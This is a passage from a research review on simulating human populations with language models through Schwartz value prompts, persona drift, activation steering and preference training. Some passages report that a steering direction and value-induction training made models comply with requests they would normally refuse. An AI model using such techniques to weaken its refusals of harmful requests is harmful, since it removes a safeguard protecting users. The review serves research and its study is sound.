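Researchers who need to reproduce the strength of correlations in a real population have more reason to collect personal data. Demographic agents' attitudes correlate too strongly, and Park and colleagues removed 60% of this excess by combining interviews and surveys. However, a long record does not guarantee realistic correlations. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas from the survey histories of a Dutch panel, and these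 failed to reproduce how respondents' answers to different questions were related.

The same personas did improve predictions of how a whole population would answer, especially on subjects tied to stable attributes and values. For this task, the best approach is to sample real value profiles or survey answers from the group, as Abels and colleagues did. A single demographic attribute is a simple, strong baseline, particularly for political questions, and any richer method should have to beat it.

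One-value prompts are weakest at predicting individuals, because everyone with the same top value gets the same prediction. Witte and colleagues matched 32% of Finns to universalism in 2014, and a universalism prompt would give the same prediction for all of them. Survey answers and interviews can be used to distinguish between these people, at least on the topics they cover.

No published study appears to compare a one-value prompt with an interview on the same people. Park and colleagues did not test value prompts, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh used value profiles but no interviews. Researchers could test this directly by giving the PVQ to people who have already been interviewed, then predicting their later answers and choices separately from their top value, their most relevant values, their full profile and their transcript. They should also test predictions from the transcript of a different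 person of the same age, gender and politics. If that transcript predicted almost as well as the participant's own, the benefit would have come from the extra text and not from information about the participant.

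## Which values resist prompting and how long the effect lasts

A simulated population needs both people who put power first and people who put benevolence first. If prompts work better for one group than for the other, the population will be skewed even if the groups are weighted correctly. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested whether a model's advice matched real users' value profiles, and sorted their results by each user's most important value.

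With Llama, every method gave the best average match for users who put a self-transcendence value first and the worst for those who put a self-enhancement value first. The table averages the published scores within each group, leaving out the three values on the borders between groups. Each pair of figures shows the correlation between the advice and the user's profile, first when the model had no information about the user and then when the prompt named the relevant values and those to play down.

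| Group of the user's top value | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.21 → 0.44 | 0.15 → 0.57 | 0.10 → 0.38 |
| Conservation | 0.15 → 0.39 | 0.13 → 0.55 | 0.07 → 0.36 |
| Openness to change | 0.13 → 0.37 | 0.07 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.34 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.01 → 0.26 | 0.00 → 0.46 | 0.04 → 0.32 |

The prompt improved the match for self-enhancement users at least as much as for self-transcendence users, by 0.25 compared with 0.23 in Llama, 0.46 compared with 0.42 in Qwen, and about 0.28 for both in Gemini. Self-enhancement users still had a lower final match because their match was lower before the prompt. These results don't support Poole and Jahanbakhsh's conclusion that self-enhancement is harder to steer.

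The contrast is sharpest between users who put power–dominance first and those who put universalism–nature first. Without any information about the users, Llama's advice had a correlation of −0.04 with the dominance group's profiles and 0.24 with the nature group's. The prompt raised these correlations to 0.23 and 0.47, so the dominance group's correlation with the prompt was about the same as the nature group's without it. A full list of nineteen values raised the dominance group's correlation only to 0.04 and the nature group's to 0.42. Each figure comes from eight users, so the averages for whole groups are more reliable.

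### Value Portrait's steering test

In *Value Portrait*, Han and colleagues tested prompts much like those of Yehudai and colleagues. They told GPT-4o that it valued one of Schwartz's ten values and defined that value. They then had it rate the same replies to everyday questions that they had used to test demographic personas. The second column below shows how much each value rose from the unprompted model under the prompt for that value. The third shows its average change under the other nine prompts.

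| Value | Its own prompt | The other nine prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | +0.66 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Hedonism | +0.77 | −0.04 | 0.81 |
| Tradition | +0.70 | +0.01 | 0.69 |
| Power | +0.55 | −0.10 | 0.65 |
| Stimulation | +0.33 | −0.18 | 0.51 |
| Benevolence | +0.11 | −0.35 | 0.46 |
| Conformity | +0.38 | +0.13 | 0.25 |
| Achievement | +0.19 | −0.02 | 0.21 |
| Self-direction | +0.48 | +0.30 | 0.18 |
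| Security | +0.56 | +0.39 | 0.17 |

The prompts for universalism and hedonism worked well, and the power prompt worked better than most. The benevolence prompt raised benevolence by only 0.11 but raised security by 1.08. Han and colleagues infer that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence.

A partial alternative explanation is that playing any person seems to make GPT-4o's answers less benevolent and more concerned with security. All 25 demographic personas lowered benevolence, by 0.45 on average, and raised security, by 0.33 on average. The benevolence prompt had a moderate effect when measured against the other value prompts instead of the unprompted model. Its side effect on security was still unusually large compared with the other nine prompts, which raised security by an average of 0.34.

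Prompting for values other than benevolence also had odd side effects. The prompted value rose more than any other in only four of the ten cases. The security prompt, for example, raised self-direction most (+0.84), although the two values are on opposite sides of the value circle.

Some of this may be measurement error. Han and colleagues linked a reply to a value if people's ratings of the reply correlated with their scores for that value at 0.3 or more, in either direction. With about 46 raters per reply, roughly 4% of unrelated reply-value pairs would meet this threshold by chance. That is about 220 of the 5,200 pairs they tested, and 549 met it. One reply that counts towards benevolence, which says that a wife should respect her husband's comfort or do more of the cooking herself, correlated slightly more strongly with power.

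### Do models fall back on prosocial answers?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh conjecture that self-enhancement scores are low because models are prosocial and cautious by default. On this account, training for helpfulness and caution favours advice that looks after other people, so a prompt about power has to counteract that training. The scores before prompting do show a prosocial default, but the similar gains from prompting give less reason to think that this default weakens the prompts.

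Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, offer some support for the conjecture. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, questionnaires on values and morality under 200 random demographic personas. For each moral concern they calculated an inertia index,

*I* = 1 − *H*/log₂ 6

where *H* is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely they spread over the six options. The index is 0 if all six are equally common and 1 if every persona gives the same answer. It averaged 0.50 for fairness and 0.46 for avoiding harm, but only 0.17 to 0.20 for group loyalty, authority and purity. Adding personas also changed the answers about fairness and harm least.

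Other answers changed considerably with the persona. In the three models with suitable data, the average tradition score rose from 2.48 for non-religious personas to 4.32 for Orthodox Christian ones, while religion had little effect on universalism. Lee and colleagues attribute the fixed answers to both safety training and training data. However, a persona's demographics give little reason to expect less concern about harm. A Buddhist farmer and a Catholic clerk may both object to cruelty to animals, and the study has no human data to show how much their answers should differ.

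A value prompt gives a model a reason to depart from its default, and a strongly worded prompt can overcome that default. In their study of value conflicts, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone "strictly governed by a single supreme principle", followed by a value and its definition. The named value became the most strongly expressed of the ten values in all 20 combinations of model and value. Power rose to first from ninth in GPT-5.2 and from last in Qwen3-Max.

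Approval was harder to change than priorities. When Zhang and colleagues asked ten models to speak in favour of a value, the answers about power still averaged −0.06 on a scale from −2 (criticism) to +2 (endorsement), and those about conformity −0.11. When they asked for criticism, universalism still scored +0.79 and self-direction +0.57, so the values that resisted criticism include independence as well as concern for others. A model can evidently recommend what a power-seeker would do without praising power, so resistance may appear greater in tests that score approval than in tests that score choices.

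Prosocial values may also look the least responsive because they already score near the top of the scale and cannot rise much. This ceiling effect could explain the result for benevolence in *Value Portrait*, where unprompted GPT-4o scored it 0.53 to 0.79 points above the model's own average, depending on the version. But universalism also started above average, by 0.26 to 0.47 points, and responded strongly.

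In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang and colleagues placed models in situations with varying economic conditions, social norms, risks and hierarchies. These situations changed power, stimulation and hedonism most, and universalism and benevolence least. A ceiling might also help explain this result. The paper is less clear about prompts meant to raise power. It lists power in Qwen2.5-7B among the values that need further training, yet also reports that a prompt raised the score from 0.44 to 0.85.

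The last possibility is that the evaluators are biased. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had GPT-4o rate how logically each answer supported its recommendation. Answers produced with the selected-values prompt scored 3.68 out of 5 when both emphasised values were personal, such as power or achievement, and 3.86 when both were social. They suspect that GPT-4o gave lower scores because of the values rather than the reasoning. Human raters gave higher scores overall, but their published ratings do not separate personal from social values.

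A second model, GPT-4o-mini, rated which values each answer expressed, so this judge cannot have caused the low correlations for self-enhancement. If GPT-4o-mini tended to miss power in a text, power-first users would have low scores both before and after prompting, but a normal gain from it. A real prosocial default would produce the same pattern. Human ratings for each value could distinguish these explanations. To test the role of training, researchers would also need to give the same prompts to models before and after training.

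### Keeping a profile and keeping a place among others

All these tests measure answers given soon after the prompt. In a simulated interview or negotiation, the value also has to last through conversation about other things. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 21 models, now several generations old. The models played 60 characters from Tolkien's novels or 50 real people. Each persona chatted briefly with a second copy of the model about grammar, jokes, poetry, history or chess, then answered the 40-item PVQ. The researchers put each item to a fresh copy of the conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

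They measured two kinds of stability. Ipsative stability is the correlation between the order of one persona's values in two conversations: does Gandalf always rate benevolence above power? Rank-order stability is the correlation between the order of the personas on one value: is Gandalf always more benevolent than Sauron? In this invented example, the first kind is perfect and the second is completely absent:

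| Persona | Topic | Benevolence | Security | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Jokes | 5.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| B | Jokes | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| A | Chess | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| B | Chess | 5.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

Both personas always rank benevolence first and power last, but which one scores higher on each value reverses when the topic changes. The personas have become almost identical. Conversely, if talking about chess lowered every persona's benevolence score by two points, their order on benevolence would stay the same, but each persona's value profile would change.

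Without personas, the most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had an ipsative stability of 0.84. When the models played fictional characters, rank-order stability was only 0.43 for Mixtral and 0.15 to 0.20 for GPT-3.5. It was somewhat higher when they played real people, at 0.50 for Mixtral. Longer conversations lowered rank-order stability while the profiles remained stable, which suggests that the personas were drifting towards a common profile.

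Lee, Lee and Cho found that adding personas barely changed the order of the model's values, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, and that three separate sets of 200 personas gave nearly identical average answers. These results show that the model's average profile is stable, but not that any persona kept its distinctive answers. The study also involved no extended conversations.

Rank-order stability matters more for a simulated population, which depends on differences between people. The cosine formula for value-prompted scores shows what happens as those differences fade. If the random part of each answer is independent between conversations, then

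rank-order stability = (*A*²/2) / (*A*²/2 + σ²)

where *A* is the strength of the prompt's effect and σ² the variance of the noise. With *A* = 1 and σ² = 0.25, stability is 0.67. If a long conversation halves *A*, it falls to 0.33, and the correlation between neighbouring values falls from 0.54 to 0.27. The value map would still look much the same, so a population can pass the map test after its members have become hard to tell apart.

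A change of task can also alter a model's values. *GYROval*, a 2026 benchmark of cultural values that used no personas, found that whether a model gave advice or acted as an agent affected its scores more than language, theme or temperature did. The shift was 0.07 on the benchmark's scale for DeepSeek v3.2 and 0.46 for GigaChat 2 Max.

### Drift in long conversations

More recent studies use the term "persona drift" for a model's gradual loss of its assigned role. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence of significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed cause is that the original instruction influences the model less as the conversation grows. Some models eventually return to their default way of answering.

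If a model returned to a prosocial default, its answers would visibly soften if it had been prompted to value power, but a model prompted to value benevolence could stop following its prompt and still give much the same answers. A test that used only benevolence would therefore overestimate how long value prompts last.

The default can also drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports conversations of up to 15 turns between Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5, which played the user. Qwen's internal activity stayed close to its usual assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in those about emotional problems or the nature of AI. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever its training reinforced most. The topic and the partner may therefore matter as much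 as the number of turns.

*ContextEcho* (2026) tracked the assistant persona in 23 models during long coding sessions. Some models drifted from it almost immediately, others drifted after tens of steps, and one hardly drifted at all. Compressing the earlier conversation into a summary did not reliably restore the persona, but a single reminder largely did.

The position of the description in the prompt may also matter. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examined agents whose persona was no longer in the system-level instructions but remained in the conversation. Models learn to treat system-level instructions as more authoritative than the conversation. The paper distinguishes a model that still represents an identity from one that speaks as that identity. A model simulating a person who values power might therefore still represent that value but no longer answer accordingly.

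*SPASM* (2026) has the measure closest to values. It repeatedly asks a simulated person about their motivations, converts each answer into an embedding, and calculates its distance from the first answer. One of the questions is meant to reveal whether a persona's motives are becoming more generic or socially acceptable. Distance alone cannot show this, because a persona devoted to power could move equally far from its first answer by becoming kinder or more ruthless. PVQ scores would show the direction of the change.

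There is little evidence on how long the effect of value prompts in particular lasts. The best comes from Rozen and colleagues, who checked the Value Anchor by presenting the questionnaire items in sequence. It passed, but every item was about values, so the task itself kept the model on the subject. In the CIVA community, each resident received its value prompt again before every decision, which avoids the problem of fading but doesn't measure it. None of these studies gave a model a short value description, let it talk at length about something else, and then repeated the questionnaire.

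Until someone does, repeating the description before each important question is a sensible precaution. However, the answers then show how the model responds to a fresh prompt, so they can no longer be used to check whether the simulated person has kept the same values throughout the conversation.

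## What changes inside the model, and how training compares

A value prompt changes only the text that a model reads. To find out what that text does, researchers examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers that it calculates at each layer for every word or word fragment. In Qwen2.5-7B each list has 3,584 numbers, so it marks a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. If replies that express power lie, on average, in one direction from replies that don't, the arrow between the two averages can serve as a steering vector for power. A researcher adds a multiple of it while the model writes:

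*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* is the vector and α is the strength. The model's output then shifts towards power, even without any mention of power in the prompt.

### Values expressed by default and on request

Models also express values when nobody asks them to. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a value prompt uses the same internal components as this unprompted expression. They had each model answer 26,334 opening questions from real chatbot conversations under two conditions. The system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for a conversation, was empty in one condition. In the other, it named and defined one of Schwartz's ten values, much as Yehudai and colleagues' prompts do.

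GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies into those that expressed the value and those that did not. For each condition, the researchers averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the second average from the first. This gave every value a default vector, which the paper calls intrinsic, and a prompted vector.

The two vectors for a value overlap but are not identical. To test the parts that differ, Han and colleagues removed from each vector whatever lay along the other. For the prompted vector *p* and the default vector *d*, the remainder is

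*p* − (*p*·*d* / *d*·*d*) *d*

They then steered Qwen2.5-7B with all four versions. The table shows how much the target value rose, averaged over ten values and five languages.

| Vector added | PVQ ratings (1 to 6) | Written answers (scored 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Default, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

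On the questionnaire, the prompted vector kept about three quarters of its effect without the overlap between the two vectors, and the default vector kept about a quarter. In written answers, both kept about half, and the prompted vector lost nearly all of its advantage over the default one. So what a prompt adds to the model's default way of expressing a value seems to matter most when the model has to pick a rating, which is how most value-prompting studies measure success.

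The overlap appears to encode the meaning of the values. When the researchers mapped the ten shared directions, values that are neighbours in Schwartz's theoretical circle tended to fall close together. For the four higher-order groups, the map matched the circle with an *R*² of 0.6 to 0.7. If that figure compares only four points, it is weaker evidence than it looks, since random maps of four points would average nearly 0.5. Stronger evidence is that the ten-value map also fit the circle better than random maps did, while a map of the directions that separate default from prompted expression showed no circle. These results don't settle why the circle appears, because imitated people, similar meanings and a memorised theory could all produce shared directions.

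Han and colleagues also traced the vectors to individual neurons, the units whose outputs add up to the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, amplifying the neurons aligned with the shared direction raised PVQ scores by 1.44 points on average. Amplifying neurons specific to prompting raised them by 0.86, and amplifying those specific to default expression raised them by 0.39.

The default-only components made language more varied. Replies steered towards achievement with the default vector often used "work" and "project", while those steered with the prompted vector used "achievement", "growth" and "goals". The overall difference in variety was small (36.2% of two-word sequences were distinct with the default vector, against 34.2% with the prompted one), but unsteered replies were also less varied when the system prompt named a value. People simulated with value prompts may therefore sound more alike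 than their questionnaire scores suggest.

The prompting-only components were partly similar across all ten values. When the researchers subtracted each default vector from its prompted counterpart, the ten differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.476, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. Adding the average difference made models more compliant with instructions in general, including some that they would normally refuse. It also helped a model follow instructions about grammatical gender in translations, but hardly helped with strict output formats that the model already handled badly.

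So a value prompt works partly by evoking the value and partly by making the model follow instructions. The method may exaggerate the second effect, because both groups of replies behind a prompted vector came from models with a value prompt, and the vector contrasts replies that followed the prompt with replies that did not. The results are also less consistent in small models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, vectors taken from English replies often lowered the target value when the questionnaire was in another language.

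### Whether steering directions form a circle

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the arrangement of values, using seven steering methods. Its dataset has about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one neutral answer. The twenty values are the nineteen in the refined theory plus objectivity, which the paper places between tolerance and independent thought.

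For each method and value, they measured the average change that steering made to the model's activations. They subtracted the average over all twenty values, much as centring subtracts a respondent's average rating, and scaled each result to the same length. The cosine similarity between two such directions is the observed relation between the values. On a circle of twenty evenly spaced values, neighbours are 18° apart, so the predicted relation for values *k* steps apart is

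*T* = cos(18° × *k*)

The score is the rank correlation between observed and predicted relations over all 190 pairs of values. Accuracy gain is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model picks the answer that expresses the target value. The table covers two models that had not yet been instruction-trained.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: correlation with theory | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy gain | Qwen3.5-9B: correlation with theory | Qwen3.5-9B: accuracy gain |
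|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.50 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.49 | 17.6 | 0.40 | 9.4 |
| Sparse activation steering | 0.42 | 19.9 | 0.51 | 10.0 |
| ODESteer | 0.31 | 6.6 | 0.27 | 9.7 |
| BiPO | 0.11 | 6.3 | 0.12 | 8.9 |
| COLD-Steer | −0.04 | 7.5 | 0.03 | 5.5 |
| OPT | −0.05 | 6.0 | 0.11 | 9.6 |
| Activations without steering | 0.24 | | 0.22 | |

The first four methods start from differences between the activations for the two kinds of answer. The simplest, contrastive activation addition, adds the average difference. The last three instead search for any change that makes the desired answer more likely, and they left the activations with less circular structure than they had without steering.

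A method can therefore steer strongly without producing coherent structure. In Qwen3.5-9B, OPT improved accuracy by 9.6 points and SphericalSteer by 9.4, but their correlations with the theory were 0.11 and 0.40. A researcher who tested only the target value would miss this difference. The separation is less clear in Llama because the three methods with the most structure also steered about three times as strongly as the rest.

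The structure affects behaviour. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value in turn and measured accuracy on the other nineteen. With the first group of methods, accuracy tended to rise on compatible values and fall on opposing ones, while with the second group the changes were almost haphazard. A method's correlation with the theory predicted this pattern better than its accuracy gain did, though the advantage was only 0.06 on one of the two main measures.

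A correlation of 0.50 is moderate, and its published *p*-value, below 10⁻¹², overstates the certainty because it treats the 190 pairs as independent, although each value appears in 19 of them. Shuffling the names of the values would give a fairer test. Part of the correlation might also come from the examples, because many source arguments express several values, so neighbouring values share material. When the researchers favoured arguments with a single label, the correlations fell, but the gap between the two groups of methods remained. The gap also remained with a new sample and after a full paraphrase of the questions and answers.

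Structure improved with scale. For contrastive activation addition, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46 between the 0.8- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, and from 0.13 to 0.41 between the 1- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. However, Gemma-4-31B (0.38) scored below the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B (0.41). Small gaps between models deserve little weight, because Llama-3.1-8B's correlation for the same method is 0.37 in this comparison but 0.50 in the table above.

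Instruction training weakened the circular structure of the steering directions. In Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation for contrastive activation addition fell from 0.46 to 0.24. Rozen and colleagues still got good value maps from instruction-trained models, so a model's answers can form a circle even if its steering directions form only a faint one.

*Steering Geometry* did not include prompting among its seven methods, so it does not show whether value prompts resemble the first group or the second. The orderly value maps in the two central studies suggest the first, but they come from answers rather than activations. Researchers could easily test this using the paper's definition of a direction. They could put a value prompt before each question, record the average change in activations, and calculate the same correlation.

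### Prompts and steering vectors in conversation

Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with contrastive activation addition in *Model vs. User*. They ran ten-turn conversations between an assistant and a simulated user about situations that set self-direction against security, or universalism against power. The user argued either for the value in the assistant's instructions or for the opposite one. After each turn, a probe, which is a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, estimated which value the assistant favoured.

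Without steering, all three assistant models favoured universalism and self-direction. When the assistant and the user favoured opposing values, the side that matched this bias prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. Prompts against the bias also lost their effect over time. In one condition, the researchers told both Llama-3.1-8B and its user to favour power. The assistant moved towards power for three or four turns, then drifted back to favouring universalism by the seventh. The researchers also tested reminders, triggered when a second model detected drift. These reduced the reversal on power in all three assistants but made no consistent difference on security.

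Steering vectors held their direction better than prompts but sometimes made the text incoherent. Prompted replies stayed about as coherent as unsteered ones, at 77 to 93 on a 100-point scale. When Liscio and colleagues used a vector to push the two smaller models towards security, the models kept repeating themselves and coherence fell to between 21 and 29. Pushing the same models towards self-direction did not cause this problem. Part of the vectors' apparent persistence is therefore of no practical use, because a steady probe score means little when the text is incoherent.

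The probe is imperfect because it was trained on separate labelled texts, nobody checked its readings of conversations against human judgements, and it measures only the gap between two values. A fall in that gap could mean that power weakened, that universalism strengthened, or both. When prompting fails, the answers are at least still readable, but a reader could easily miss the failure because the simulated person still talks fluently, with different priorities.

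### Training a value into a model

Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns text into activations. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) compares training with prompting for 15 traits, including empathy, creativity, honesty and deception. *Steering Geometry* does not make this comparison. However, the traits are ways of replying, while Schwartz's values are goals, so the study cannot test his circle of values.

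The researchers searched existing datasets for pairs of replies in which only one reply expressed the trait. They then trained models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred reply in a pair more likely and the other less likely. To test the results, they asked eight models to write 6,360 pieces on political topics and counted how often the trait appeared. The averages below weight the models equally.

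| Models | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three base models | 1.6% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 24.1% |
| Five instruction-trained models | 2.8% | 34.4% | 4.2% | 39.2% |

Prompting did almost nothing to the base models, and training did little to the others. By contrast, a Qwen base model took on opposing personas in Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' value conflicts, but there the scenarios themselves made the two values compete. The training was also mild. When the researchers combined training with a prompt, a setting that let the models move further from their starting point raised creativity from 22% to 51%, so stronger training might narrow the gap with prompting.

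Models trained and prompted for one trait also expressed related ones. Those given creativity also expressed innovation, and those given justice expressed fairness. Some other changes had no obvious connection to the target trait. All 15 traits made models express more empathy and validate users more. Human-like language increased overall, although claims to have desires became less common. Open-mindedness produced the most talk of emotions, and humour led some models to imply that they had a body.

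Arora and colleagues also counted refusals of harmful requests. Refusals rose with empathy, honesty, legality and privacy, and fell with violence and deception. Creativity lowered refusals the most, although it sounds harmless. Scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed, so an ordinary check of the model's abilities would not have revealed these effects.

The researchers measured human-like language and refusals in models that had both the training and a value prompt, so their results can't show how much of each change came from training. The prompt alone might cause some of it. For a simulated population, a general rise in warmth would be a serious flaw, because it would make the people devoted to power more like those devoted to benevolence.

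### Active and restrained statements

A much smaller training set can change a model's ratings. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) wrote 594 statements about Schwartz's ten values and turned them into 16,000 questionnaire items by varying the instructions. To lower a value, they trained a model to rate that value's statements 1 out of 6 and all other statements as it usually would.

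On new statements, the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average in three models, while the other values moved by only 0.2 to 0.6. This precision has a drawback, because according to the value circle, a person who stops caring about power should care more about universalism. This training rewards the model for keeping universalism unchanged, whereas a value prompt lets it change.

To see whether the change reached beyond questionnaires, the researchers used Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. In one, the writer refuses to lend money to a struggling friend. Someone who cares a lot about security should side with the writer, and someone who doesn't should side with the friend. The model's verdict could be "wrong", "not wrong" or "neutral", and the score was

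gain = Σ *w*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ after − *p*ᵢ before)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of verdict *i*. The weight *w*ᵢ is 1 for the verdict expected of someone who cares little about the value, −1 for the opposite verdict and 0.5 for the third. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from the opposite verdict to the expected one therefore gives a gain of 20.

The average gain was 5.1 for Falcon3-7B, 10.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 18.5 for Qwen3-8B. Preference optimisation and steering vectors built from the same statements gained at most 1.2. Nie and colleagues did not test prompting, so they cannot say whether two sentences telling the model that it cares little about security would have done as well.

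Conformity failed in all three models. Its ratings fell, but the verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. The researchers noticed that three quarters of the conformity statements contained words of restraint, such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", whereas most other values had more active wording. They rewrote the conformity statements in an active style and made the statements for three other values more restrained. The table shows the gains before and after this rewriting for the values with complete results.

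| Value and change of style | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity, restrained to active | −3.6 → 3.6 | −2.4 → 2.8 | −3.0 → 2.0 |
| Benevolence, active to restrained | 3.5 → −0.6 | 9.0 → 1.3 | 14.0 → 10.4 |
| Universalism, active to restrained | 3.6 → −0.2 | 8.2 → 2.2 | 14.6 → −11.8 |

All nine changes went in the expected direction, but some rewrites may have altered the meaning as well as the style. One self-direction statement about "establishing my own goals" became a remark that clear personal goals help maintain motivation, which drops the idea of choosing for oneself. Such changes in meaning could explain a weaker effect.

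The finding still suggests an experiment for value prompts. Schwartz defines conformity as restraint from actions that might upset others, so a prompt that quotes this definition mostly describes what the person avoids rather than what they do. Researchers could compare that prompt with one describing someone who actively keeps a group running smoothly.

Nie and colleagues also tried raising values by training the ratings towards 6. This had much less effect on verdicts, probably because most ratings were already high. Value prompts have mostly been used to raise values, so training may complement them in simulations that need people who care unusually little about something.

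### Cost, reversibility and strength

A value prompt adds a few dozen words to each request, works on models whose weights aren't public, and stops having an effect once the researcher deletes it. Steering requires access to the activations, sets of contrasting examples, and a search for the right layer and strength. Han and colleagues chose the strongest setting that lowered the score on a general knowledge test by less than five points. It isn't obvious that a prompt would cause a similar drop.

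Training takes the most work, but Nie and colleagues needed only about three hours on one high-end graphics processor for each run, and they put the total for all ten values at around 60 hours of processor time. Like Arora and colleagues, they store the changes in a small adapter beside the original weights. Removing the adapter reverses the training and is nearly as easy as deleting a prompt, but each new model needs new adapters.

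Mixed profiles are harder to build with vectors than with words. *VIAS* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that simply adding vectors for different values can make them interfere with one another or damage fluency. Still, Poole and Jahanbakhsh matched users' values most closely when they combined prompts with steering or training, although the advice was judged somewhat less logical.

Prompting is the sensible starting point for simulating a population with instruction-trained models, and a more invasive method should have to outperform it on the same test. The case for training is clearer for base models, which didn't respond to the prompts Arora and colleagues used. Steering vectors can also serve as a check on questionnaire results, because they add no words to the model's input and so avoid the problem of the prompt and the questionnaire sharing wording.
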